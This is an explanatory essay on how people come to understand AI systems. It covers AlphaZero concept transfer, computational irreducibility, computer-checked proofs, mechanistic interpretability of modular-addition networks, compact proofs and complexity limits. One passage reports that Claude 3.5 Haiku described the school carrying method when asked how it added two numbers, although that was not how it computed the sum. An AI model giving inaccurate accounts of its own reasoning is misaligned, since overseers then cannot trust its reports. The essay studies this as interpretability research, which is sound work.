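In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for concepts and kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. The grandmasters first tried to choose the best move in positions that illustrated these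 concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices. All four did better when they then tried new positions of the same kind.

The grandmasters learned from examples, as Leko had, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. They may have acquired an idea they could use in many positions, or only become more willing to consider the kind of move AlphaZero prefers. With only four players and no comparison group, we can't distinguish these possibilities from each other or from the effects of ordinary practice. The evidence of understanding would be stronger if the grandmasters could say when a concept applies and when it would mislead, and if other players improved after hearing their explanation.

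## Understanding without running every step

A grandmaster who could say when one of AlphaZero's concepts applies, and when it would mislead, could predict part of the program's play without running it. Some philosophers think that understanding is this kind of foresight. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) proposed that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its qualitatively characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who knows the theory that a gas consists of molecules in constant motion can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise, though they need an equation to say by how much.

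### Foreseeing what an algorithm will do

A person can show that they understand an algorithm by predicting how it will behave without running every step. Quicksort puts a list in order by picking one item, splitting the others into a pile of smaller items and a pile of larger ones, then doing the same to each pile until no pile has more than one item. A person who understands quicksort can tell that the list will end up in order whichever items the program picks, because each split puts the picked item in its final place. They can also predict when it will be slow. If the program always picks the first item and the list is already in order, one of the two piles is empty every time. They can see from the empty piles that this is a bad case, without calculating that 1,000 items take 499,500 comparisons, against about 11,000 on average for a shuffled list.

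A person who knows the rules of Monte Carlo tree search can also predict some of its mistakes without running it. Suppose a move leaves the opponent 50 replies, one that wins for the opponent and 49 that lose. Random continuations find the winning reply only once in 50 tries, so the search at first rates a terrible move as a 98% success. After enough rounds it corrects this, because it comes to favour the opponent's winning reply. The person can therefore predict that the search will sometimes blunder when it has few rounds and the opponent has a single good reply, but still can't say which move it will choose in an ordinary position.

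Foresight therefore differs from simulation. A clerk who sorts one list by hand gets an exact answer for that list but may learn nothing about any other, while the person who pictures the empty pile gets a rough answer for every list that is already sorted. Foresight also differs from having a short description. The code and key are a short description of the cipher table, but someone who has them can still foresee almost nothing about a particular row without running the cipher, because cryptographers designed it to be unpredictable.

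De Regt and Dieks require a person's ability to foresee results to come from the theory. A Go player who had studied thousands of AlphaGo's games might know its style well enough to often guess its next move, yet know nothing about tree search or neural networks and so not know how the program works.

The criterion is vague about which consequences are "characteristic". A person who describes the lock's altered table as "parity" foresees every answer except the one that opens the lock. Two people can also foresee different things about the same decision. In a discussion under a 2020 post by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, a commenter imagined asking a human and a robot to explain a chess move. The human says he wanted to be more aggressive and will bring his bishop in next. The robot, which searches ahead and assumes the best reply at every turn, says it examined 918,912 moves and countermoves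 and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the human's answer was more likely to reveal mistakes about chess, and the robot's more likely to reveal mistakes in its method, such as not looking far enough ahead.

### Rules that may allow no shortcut

If an algorithm has no shortcut, the only way to find its exact results is to carry out its steps. Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), calls such processes computationally irreducible and argues that even very simple rules often produce them. In his best-known examples, a fixed rule determines each new row of 0s and 1s from the row before.

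Rule 60 has a shortcut. A cell in the new row is 1 if either the cell in the same place in the old row or that cell's left neighbour was 1, but not both. Starting from a single 1, this produces Pascal's triangle with odd numbers replaced by 1 and even numbers by 0. By a nineteenth-century theorem, the cell k places along row n is 1 exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of n. A person can therefore find the value of any cell in row 1,000,000 by comparing 20 pairs of binary digits. They can also see that the 63 cells after the first are all 0 and the next one is 1, because the binary form of 1,000,000 ends in exactly six 0s.

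Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell takes its left neighbour's value. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of that value. Starting from a single 1, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and continues without any obvious pattern. A computer applying the rule step by step has to work out about 500 billion cells to reach the column's millionth entry.

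Several results support the general idea of irreducibility. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems need more time than others. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in n². Matthew Cook proved that a related rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if the first row is suitable. Together with Turing's work, this implies that no general method can answer every question about what Rule 110 eventually does. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that if many processors working at once could predict Rule 110 extremely fast, they could also solve every efficiently solvable problem extremely fast. Most complexity theorists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

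Wolfram's larger claims are conjectures. One is that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, which would make irreducibility the norm. Another is that Rule 30 has no shortcut. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling the then-open question of whether finding the nth entry of its centre column takes at least about n steps.

Even if Rule 30 has no shortcut, people can foresee some of its consequences. It follows from the rule that the pattern grows by one cell on each side in every row, and that both end cells are always 1. There is also a short proof that no two neighbouring columns can both end up repeating forever. Any two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left. If both repeated from some row onwards, that column would also repeat from the same row, and so would every column further left. But a column far enough to the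 left contains only 0s for longer than one repetition from that row before its first 1, so it can't be repeating.

By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, people partly understand Rule 30. They know the centre column looks random mainly from running the rule, rather than from seeing why it must look that way.

Irreducibility also can't be the whole reason trained networks are hard to understand. A computer finishes the digit network's calculation in a fraction of a second, so anyone who wants a particular answer can run it. But people still don't know why the network gives that answer, and a faster way to calculate it wouldn't necessarily tell them.

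### Knowing one level and not another

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all the elements that matter for knowledge of it. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so the same program may be opaque to a doctor and clear to its programmer. Humphreys suggested that slowing a computation until a person could examine each step would, in principle, make it transparent.

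Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed isn't the problem. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but a person can examine a record of it afterwards. Reading the record of a long computation could take more than a lifetime, and even someone who finished might not know how the steps work together or how much each contributed. Creel makes a similar objection to Lipton's time limit. A person may be able to follow one easy path, such as an input that immediately produces an error message, and still not understand the model as a whole. Following every path would be enough, but nobody could do that, or know that they had done it, without some map of how the program's parts fit together.

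Creel divides transparency into three forms:

| Form | What a person knows | A fault they might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | A quick fix in a climate model that has no basis in theory but changes the results |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | A coding error that affects numerical accuracy |
| Run | What happened on a particular machine with particular data | A cosmic ray that changes a stored bit |

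A person can understand an algorithm, its code, or a particular run of the program without understanding the other two. Cosmologists knew which calculation two standard software packages were supposed to perform, but found coding errors only when they compared the results. An astronomer who flies a telescope under a balloon could know both the algorithm and the code without knowing that cosmic rays had corrupted the data. A defendant could also know both without knowing that a program used to predict reoffending had relied on arrest records distorted by unequal policing.

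The digit network is the reverse case, because someone who works through one picture by hand knows everything about that run, including the intermediate values, but not which algorithm the weights carry out. They may still know the algorithm that trained the network. Creel distinguishes that algorithm from the one the network learned, much as Barnett did.

Because a person can understand a program at one of these levels and not another, "does anyone understand this program?" often has no single answer. The levels don't specify how much knowledge is enough at each one, which Creel thinks depends on the task. A physicist whose program keeps only 100 of 600 million particle collisions every second may want to know the algorithm, while an engineer who suspects a faulty detector needs to examine the particular run.

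### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians have argued about this for decades, because they want a proof both to establish that a theorem is true and to show why. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem did the first but not the second. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken imagined the smallest map that needed a fifth colour, and showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, because one could always colour a smaller map with four colours and adapt the result to the whole. The computation took more than a thousand hours.

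A person can follow this plan in a few minutes but couldn't check all the cases by hand. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it and see that it is correct. He wrote that if they accept the four-colour theorem, they have changed what they mean by a proof, because they now rely partly on something like an experiment. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose results are so reliable that people come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof even when they can't follow his reasoning.

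In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof of the four color theorem that the software Coq could check in full. This removed most of the worry about programming errors but made the proof no easier for a person to survey. People have to trust the checker, a fairly small program, and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to follow the argument.

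A short proof shows the difference. Suppose the square root of 2 is a fraction p/q in its lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and so is p. That makes p² divisible by 4, so q² and q are even too, and the fraction wasn't in its lowest terms. A checker can confirm every line. A person who understands the proof can also say that it works for 3 if "even" becomes "divisible by 3", and that it must fail for 4, since the square root of 4 is 2. It fails because p² can be divisible by 4 when p isn't, as when p is 2. This is foresight in de Regt and Dieks's sense, applied to a proof.

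Tymoczko's Simon became less far-fetched in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, the proof checker that researchers also use for busy beaver machines, but OpenAI accepts that some of those without one may contain errors. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), several of the papers have already needed retraction or amendment. The article also describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have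 gone straight into the bin".

Mathematicians had objected before this release. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* describes a 166-page paper with little of the explanation that mathematicians usually give. Three days later, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes passages in which the signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warn that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared it to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

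Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that the classification of finite simple groups, which human mathematicians produced over decades, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can absorb. He thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to understand an AI system's proofs too.

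People may still be able to understand the ideas in an unreadable manuscript if someone finds and writes down a clear explanation. People edited the October paper on the Riemann zeta function to make it readable, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also claims that other researchers have already built on a disproof that an OpenAI model found in May. If so, those researchers learned more from the argument than that its conclusion is correct. It is too early to know how many of the October results will be useful in this way.

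### Understanding by parts and by groups

Engineers already divide the understanding of complicated machines among themselves, as Nguyen expects mathematicians to do. When a commenter on Filan's post doubted that anyone understands a laptop down to its logic gates, Filan replied that nobody has to. He said that somebody must understand each intermediate part and somebody must know how the parts combine to do what the laptop does, but these can be different people. He thought it was enough to assume some random rate of error in individual gates. The person who first raised the laptop example agreed, and said he had only meant to show how hard such understanding is to achieve.

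A team of engineers understands a laptop, though no member does all the work, because each can rely on a short account of the other parts. An engineer who works on the memory can foresee what will happen if it fills up and can explain this to colleagues who know nothing about its circuits. A succession of Turing's clerks also divides the work, but each clerk knows only which symbol to write next.

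In the same discussion, one participant said that laptops "did not fall out of the sky one day" but developed over years in which people understood each part as they built it. Networks trained all at once don't develop that way. The original critic answered that developers could build a neural network one small module at a time, but it would probably perform worse than one trained all at once. As a compromise, he suggested that developers train a moderately capable network, work out what its modules do, and then use those modules to train a better one.

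Wei Dai, a computer scientist, doubted that a network trained only for capability would have parts people could understand. He expected that anyone who translated a human-level system into readable code would find so many modules, with so many interactions, that no team could understand it. He called the likely result "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". The interactions matter more than the number of parts. If each of 100 modules interacts with only three others, a team has 150 connections to learn. If every module interacts with every other, the team has 4,950, not counting effects that involve three or more modules.

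Filan replied that training could encourage a simpler structure. He was studying how to make networks modular, and thought solutions were lacking partly because people had put little effort into the problem. He also expected intelligence to have a fairly simple mathematical core. The commenter who had quoted Wei Dai doubted that this core would help much, because simple theories of intelligence take far too much computing to use directly. In the commenter's view, people would mostly need to understand the tricks that make a real system fast enough. Filan answered that such tricks can have a mathematical basis too, as they often do in the study of algorithms.

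The critic was also concerned about cost. He estimated in 2020 that researchers had spent about ten person-years, worth $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier that cost about $50 to train. Later work should be cheaper because researchers know better what to look for, but he expected the effort to grow faster than the size of the networks.

He also warned that descriptions of modules are never quite accurate, and the inaccuracies could hide dangerous behaviour. Filan suggested retraining each module to fit its description more closely, so that any remaining errors would be unrelated and would reduce performance instead of causing a catastrophe. The critic proposed replacing the module with the description, if it ran fast enough. He guessed that this would work badly, because a complicated module may have no description that is both simple and accurate.

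## Short explanations of trained neural networks

Filan set out the aim behind this discussion in 2018. He wanted tools that produce pseudocode (informal program code) from a trained network, which developers could read without running the system. The pseudocode could use large operations such as "sort" or "detect cats", each with its own pseudocode, and so on down to pieces small enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

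Filan set two main conditions. Putting the pieces back together should give the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. The operations should also mean something to the reader. For a 256-layer image classifier, "apply the first 128 layers, then the other 128" is accurate but unhelpful. He expected research on compressing networks to be useful. For example, if a network works just as well with its weights rounded, readers can ignore the last digits.

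### A network that adds modulo 113

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) came close to this aim for a network that does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder after dividing 150 by 113. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the others right.

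This network takes more space to write out than the table of its answers, since it has about 227,000 weights, or 18 for every entry in the table. Everyone knew a short description of its behaviour in advance, "add and take the remainder", but nobody knew how the network does this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate results also match the network's. The addition rule is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

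Nanda and colleagues found that the network works roughly as follows:

1. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πk/113 times the number. Here k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round in order like the hours on a clock, and with k = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b. Since it has only the sine and cosine of each angle, it relies on identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
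3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because a wrong answer may be close to the right one on some of the circles but not on all five.

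The researchers tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while deleting everything else reduced its loss by 70%. A formula with one term for each frequency accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores.

A person could remember five numbers and a page of trigonometry, so with this explanation they could pass the blank-paper test. They would also know why the network gives correct answers for pairs that were not in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a few shared waves can represent the whole addition table, which would otherwise need a separate entry for each pair. It adds that a network does not have to follow the formula literally.

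The account is incomplete. A single frequency explains at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the hidden layer's 512 units, but not in the other 79. The account also describes the layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer computes the outputs. An explanation is needed because the identities require multiplication, whereas each unit only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero.

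### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a very similar network can add in a different way. They used addition modulo 59 and held the network's attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes, constant so that it could no longer help with multiplication. This network averages the two points on the circle to get their midpoint, rather than adding their angles.

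On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call the earlier method the Clock and this one the Pizza, because its lines divide the circle into slices. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the Clock has to multiply parts of the two inputs together, while the Pizza just adds them.

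A person who knows the Pizza method can predict where it will fail. If two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. When the researchers removed all but one circle from their network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every answer wrong for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Someone who believed the network was using the Clock would not have predicted these mistakes, since the Clock's scores depend only on the sum of the inputs.

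Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the hidden layer of a Pizza network does. A midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, so the layer has to double that angle. It does this in roughly the way a student estimates the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and the total area is proportional to the cosine the network needs. In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles gave this area to within 3 to 5%.

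However, the Clock formula fitted the whole network's output scores better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. Most units carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which makes up for the Pizza method's weakness on opposite numbers. The Pizza account was right about the main mechanism but did not fully describe what the network computes.

Researchers still disagree about how many algorithms neural networks learn for modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. For instance, if the first two remainders are 3 and 10,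 the third is 10. On their account, each frequency similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. They compare the two versions to programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

Both sides can be right if they describe different levels. In Creel's terms, McCracken and colleagues describe the algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues describe how the network carries it out. The more abstract account is shorter and covers more networks, but it doesn't predict the Pizza's trouble with opposite numbers.

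McCracken and colleagues also argue that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, while the addition table grows with its square. Their claim covers networks with several layers or with a trainable first step that assigns each number a position. Simpler networks can use far more. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes one that adds modulo 23 and uses all 11 possible frequencies.

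A good fit is weak evidence that a short formula describes the right mechanism. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from a pure Clock and a pure Pizza, and found that each one's formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. Telling them apart requires looking at cases where they disagree, such as numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

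*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure the value of such an explanation. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most. The researchers then examined how much computation it takes to prove that a network answers correctly for at least a certain proportion of inputs.

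The longest proof uses no understanding at all. It runs the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the correct answers.

A shorter proof uses the way these networks combine their inputs. Take the input 7, 40, 12, 3. If the network gives the right answer for every related input that contains only 40, 3 and at most one of 7 and 12, it must also give the right answer for the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers hardly affects the network's output, so the proof can assume the worst order in each case.

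The shortest proofs use the whole account of the mechanism. They keep the parts of the calculation that the account explains and assume that everything else does as much harm as it could. For example, the last number in the input has a small direct effect on the output. The proof finds the most damaging effect any last number could have and assumes that it always occurs, instead of checking the effect for every combination of last number and largest number.

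The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with times for a clerk who does 720,000 operations in a working year.

| Proof | Operations | Time for a clerk | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 195 million years | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 47 years | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2^21 | 3 years | 70.2% |

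Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, partly because the account isn't perfectly accurate. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the account more closely. Additional knowledge could also improve a proof without making it longer. One version of the shortest proof guaranteed only 34.9%, but using the fact that some parts of the calculation barely vary raised this to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

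The compact-proof method measures understanding by the computation it saves. Someone who knows why a network works can skip cases, much as the parity rule replaces a million separate facts. If researchers base a proof on a plausible but false explanation, the parts they ignored turn out to be large, and the guarantee falls towards zero. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

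But an explanation can be good even if the guarantee is weak. For the hidden layer that Yip and colleagues studied, the quick proof could only bound the error at 48 to 70%, when the actual error was 3 to 5%. Gross and colleagues trace much of this problem to small errors with no known pattern. A hundred errors of size 1 that are equally likely to be positive or negative usually add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show why they cancel. Such errors accumulate from one part of a network to the next. The researchers suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation.

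A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, so this proof wouldn't help someone looking for the one input that opens a lock. Unlike forward-simulation experiments, compact proofs don't test people. A computer might find a short proof that nobody can follow, as the busy beaver deciders often do. The networks were also tiny, with about 8,300 weights each and no hidden layer like the one in the addition network.

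### Description length as a goal

Some researchers use description length to choose between explanations, or train networks so that short explanations exist. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses the intermediate values of the network being studied as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something people recognise, such as French text or a closing bracket.

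GPT-2 small represents each token at a given layer with 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at seven bits each. Suppose that a dictionary has 25,000 features and a typical token uses 65 of them. Identifying each feature takes 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes another seven, so the token takes about 1,405 bits, roughly a quarter of the original. The dictionary itself takes 134 million bits, so using it shortens the total description only after about 34,000 tokens.

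Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) that researchers choose the autoencoder with the shortest total description for a given level of error. Until then, researchers had mostly tried to use as few features as possible for each token. Taken to the extreme, that leads to a look-up table, a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text and only one feature active for each text. Just naming an entry would take about 2,000 bits for texts of 128 tokens, so choosing by description length rules it out.

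Even the shortest description may be hard to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that zipping a file doesn't obviously help anyone understand it. A sparse autoencoder describes the values inside a network, not the calculation that produces them, and a person would still have to learn the thousands of entries in its dictionary.

Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to the weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They look for simple components and try to minimize how many the network needs for any one input, so that a description of what the network does with that input only has to cover those few. They tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored five features in two dimensions, and the method recovered a component for each.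 Another computed 100 simple functions with 50 hidden units. A follow-up later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method less sensitive to its settings and applied it to slightly larger toy networks.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the right kind of quotation mark. People can follow the procedure that remained. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and the model then copies the type of the opening mark. On average, the parts needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that performed equally well.

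Sparse models are less capable for their size, however, and the researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models this readable. They also chose the tasks themselves, and a person who understands how the model closes quotation marks still doesn't understand most of what it does. The sparse Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote was easier to explain as a whole, but it was far smaller and only played Breakout.

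### Results on larger models

Some of what researchers learned from the small networks also applies to large language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with six to eight billion parameters. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles, and appear to add them with a version of the Clock.

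Lindsey and colleagues, in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produce 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which gives the right answer but is not how it had computed the sum.

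These explanations cover single abilities or single answers, not whole models. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only part of the mechanism. So nobody has explained a whole large language model with anything like Filan's pseudocode.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

All this work assumes that there are explanations to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about how a system such as a trained network behaves, provided the system belongs to a certain class of intelligences. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms assume that people have good explanations and as much time, paper and computing as they need. The principle would be false if networks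 relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make intelligible to people.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed without at least the weak form. They haven't defined the class of intelligences it covers. They compare the principle to Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers, and it faces the same objection about time and memory.

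Generalisation is one reason to expect trained networks to have short explanations. A network that trains on 30% of an addition table and gets the rest right must have picked up some regularity, and regularities allow shorter descriptions. No network could do this with a table filled in by tossing a coin. Successful networks therefore probably have some structure to describe, but people may not be able to find the description or use it, as the cipher table and AlphaGo Zero's training recipe show.

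Small networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but they seemed to use every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been using the wrong kind of frequency, one suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents, as people once did with logarithm tables. For instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few clear frequencies remain. The network turns out to be adding exponents, a familiar method that nobody had thought to look for.

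However, mathematicians understood modular arithmetic long before anyone trained a network to do it, so these successes show that people can recognise a familiar idea inside a network, but not that they can learn an unfamiliar one. The improvement of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves is better evidence of such learning, although practice might explain it. The many prompts for which tracing failed and the patternless errors that Gross and colleagues found count against the principle, as does Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that knowledge of a complicated world has any compact description.

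None of this evidence is decisive. A failure to explain a network may mean that no explanation exists or that, as with multiplication, researchers haven't yet found the right way to look at it. The weak form is also hard to test until someone specifies what counts as "most" of a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying among researchers that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". By that standard, people may understand a network well enough to improve it but not well enough to guarantee that it is safe.

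### Questions that are hard to answer about any network

Even if good explanations exist, there may be no efficient way to find them. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer three questions about a model whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts. The first is how few facts would have to change to reverse a decision. The second is which facts form the smallest set that settles the decision, whatever the other facts are. The third is, when only some facts are known, how many ways of filling in the rest would lead to a yes.

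| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Number of completions that give a yes | Easy | Hard | Hard |

A question is "easy" if an efficient algorithm for it exists, and "hard" if nobody knows of one and finding one would also solve thousands of other famous problems efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Every question is at least as hard for neural networks as for the other models, as people might expect. But neither trees nor linear models are always easier than the other, which supports Lipton's view that no family of models is inherently interpretable.

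Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham obtained similar results in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), which studies the search for circuits, parts of a network that are enough to produce a certain behaviour. Finding the smallest circuit is hard in most versions of the problem, and often remains hard when an approximate answer would do or when the circuit is small. Some weaker goals are easy, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it needs in order to work.

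These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every possible network, unless those famous problems turn out to be easy. The proofs rely on networks that someone could build to encode a difficult puzzle, such as a lock that only the solution opens. Training may rarely produce such networks, and researchers can try to avoid them, as Gao and colleagues do by forcing weights to zero. But a developer who suspects that someone has hidden something in a network may face this kind of puzzle.

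Finding the smallest set of facts that determines the output is hard for decision trees in general, but anyone can do it for a tree of seven questions. An explanation may also be easy to follow even if it was hard to find, like the winning method for Nim. Nanda and colleagues did a great deal of manual work to discover how their network adds, but a reader can learn the method in an afternoon.
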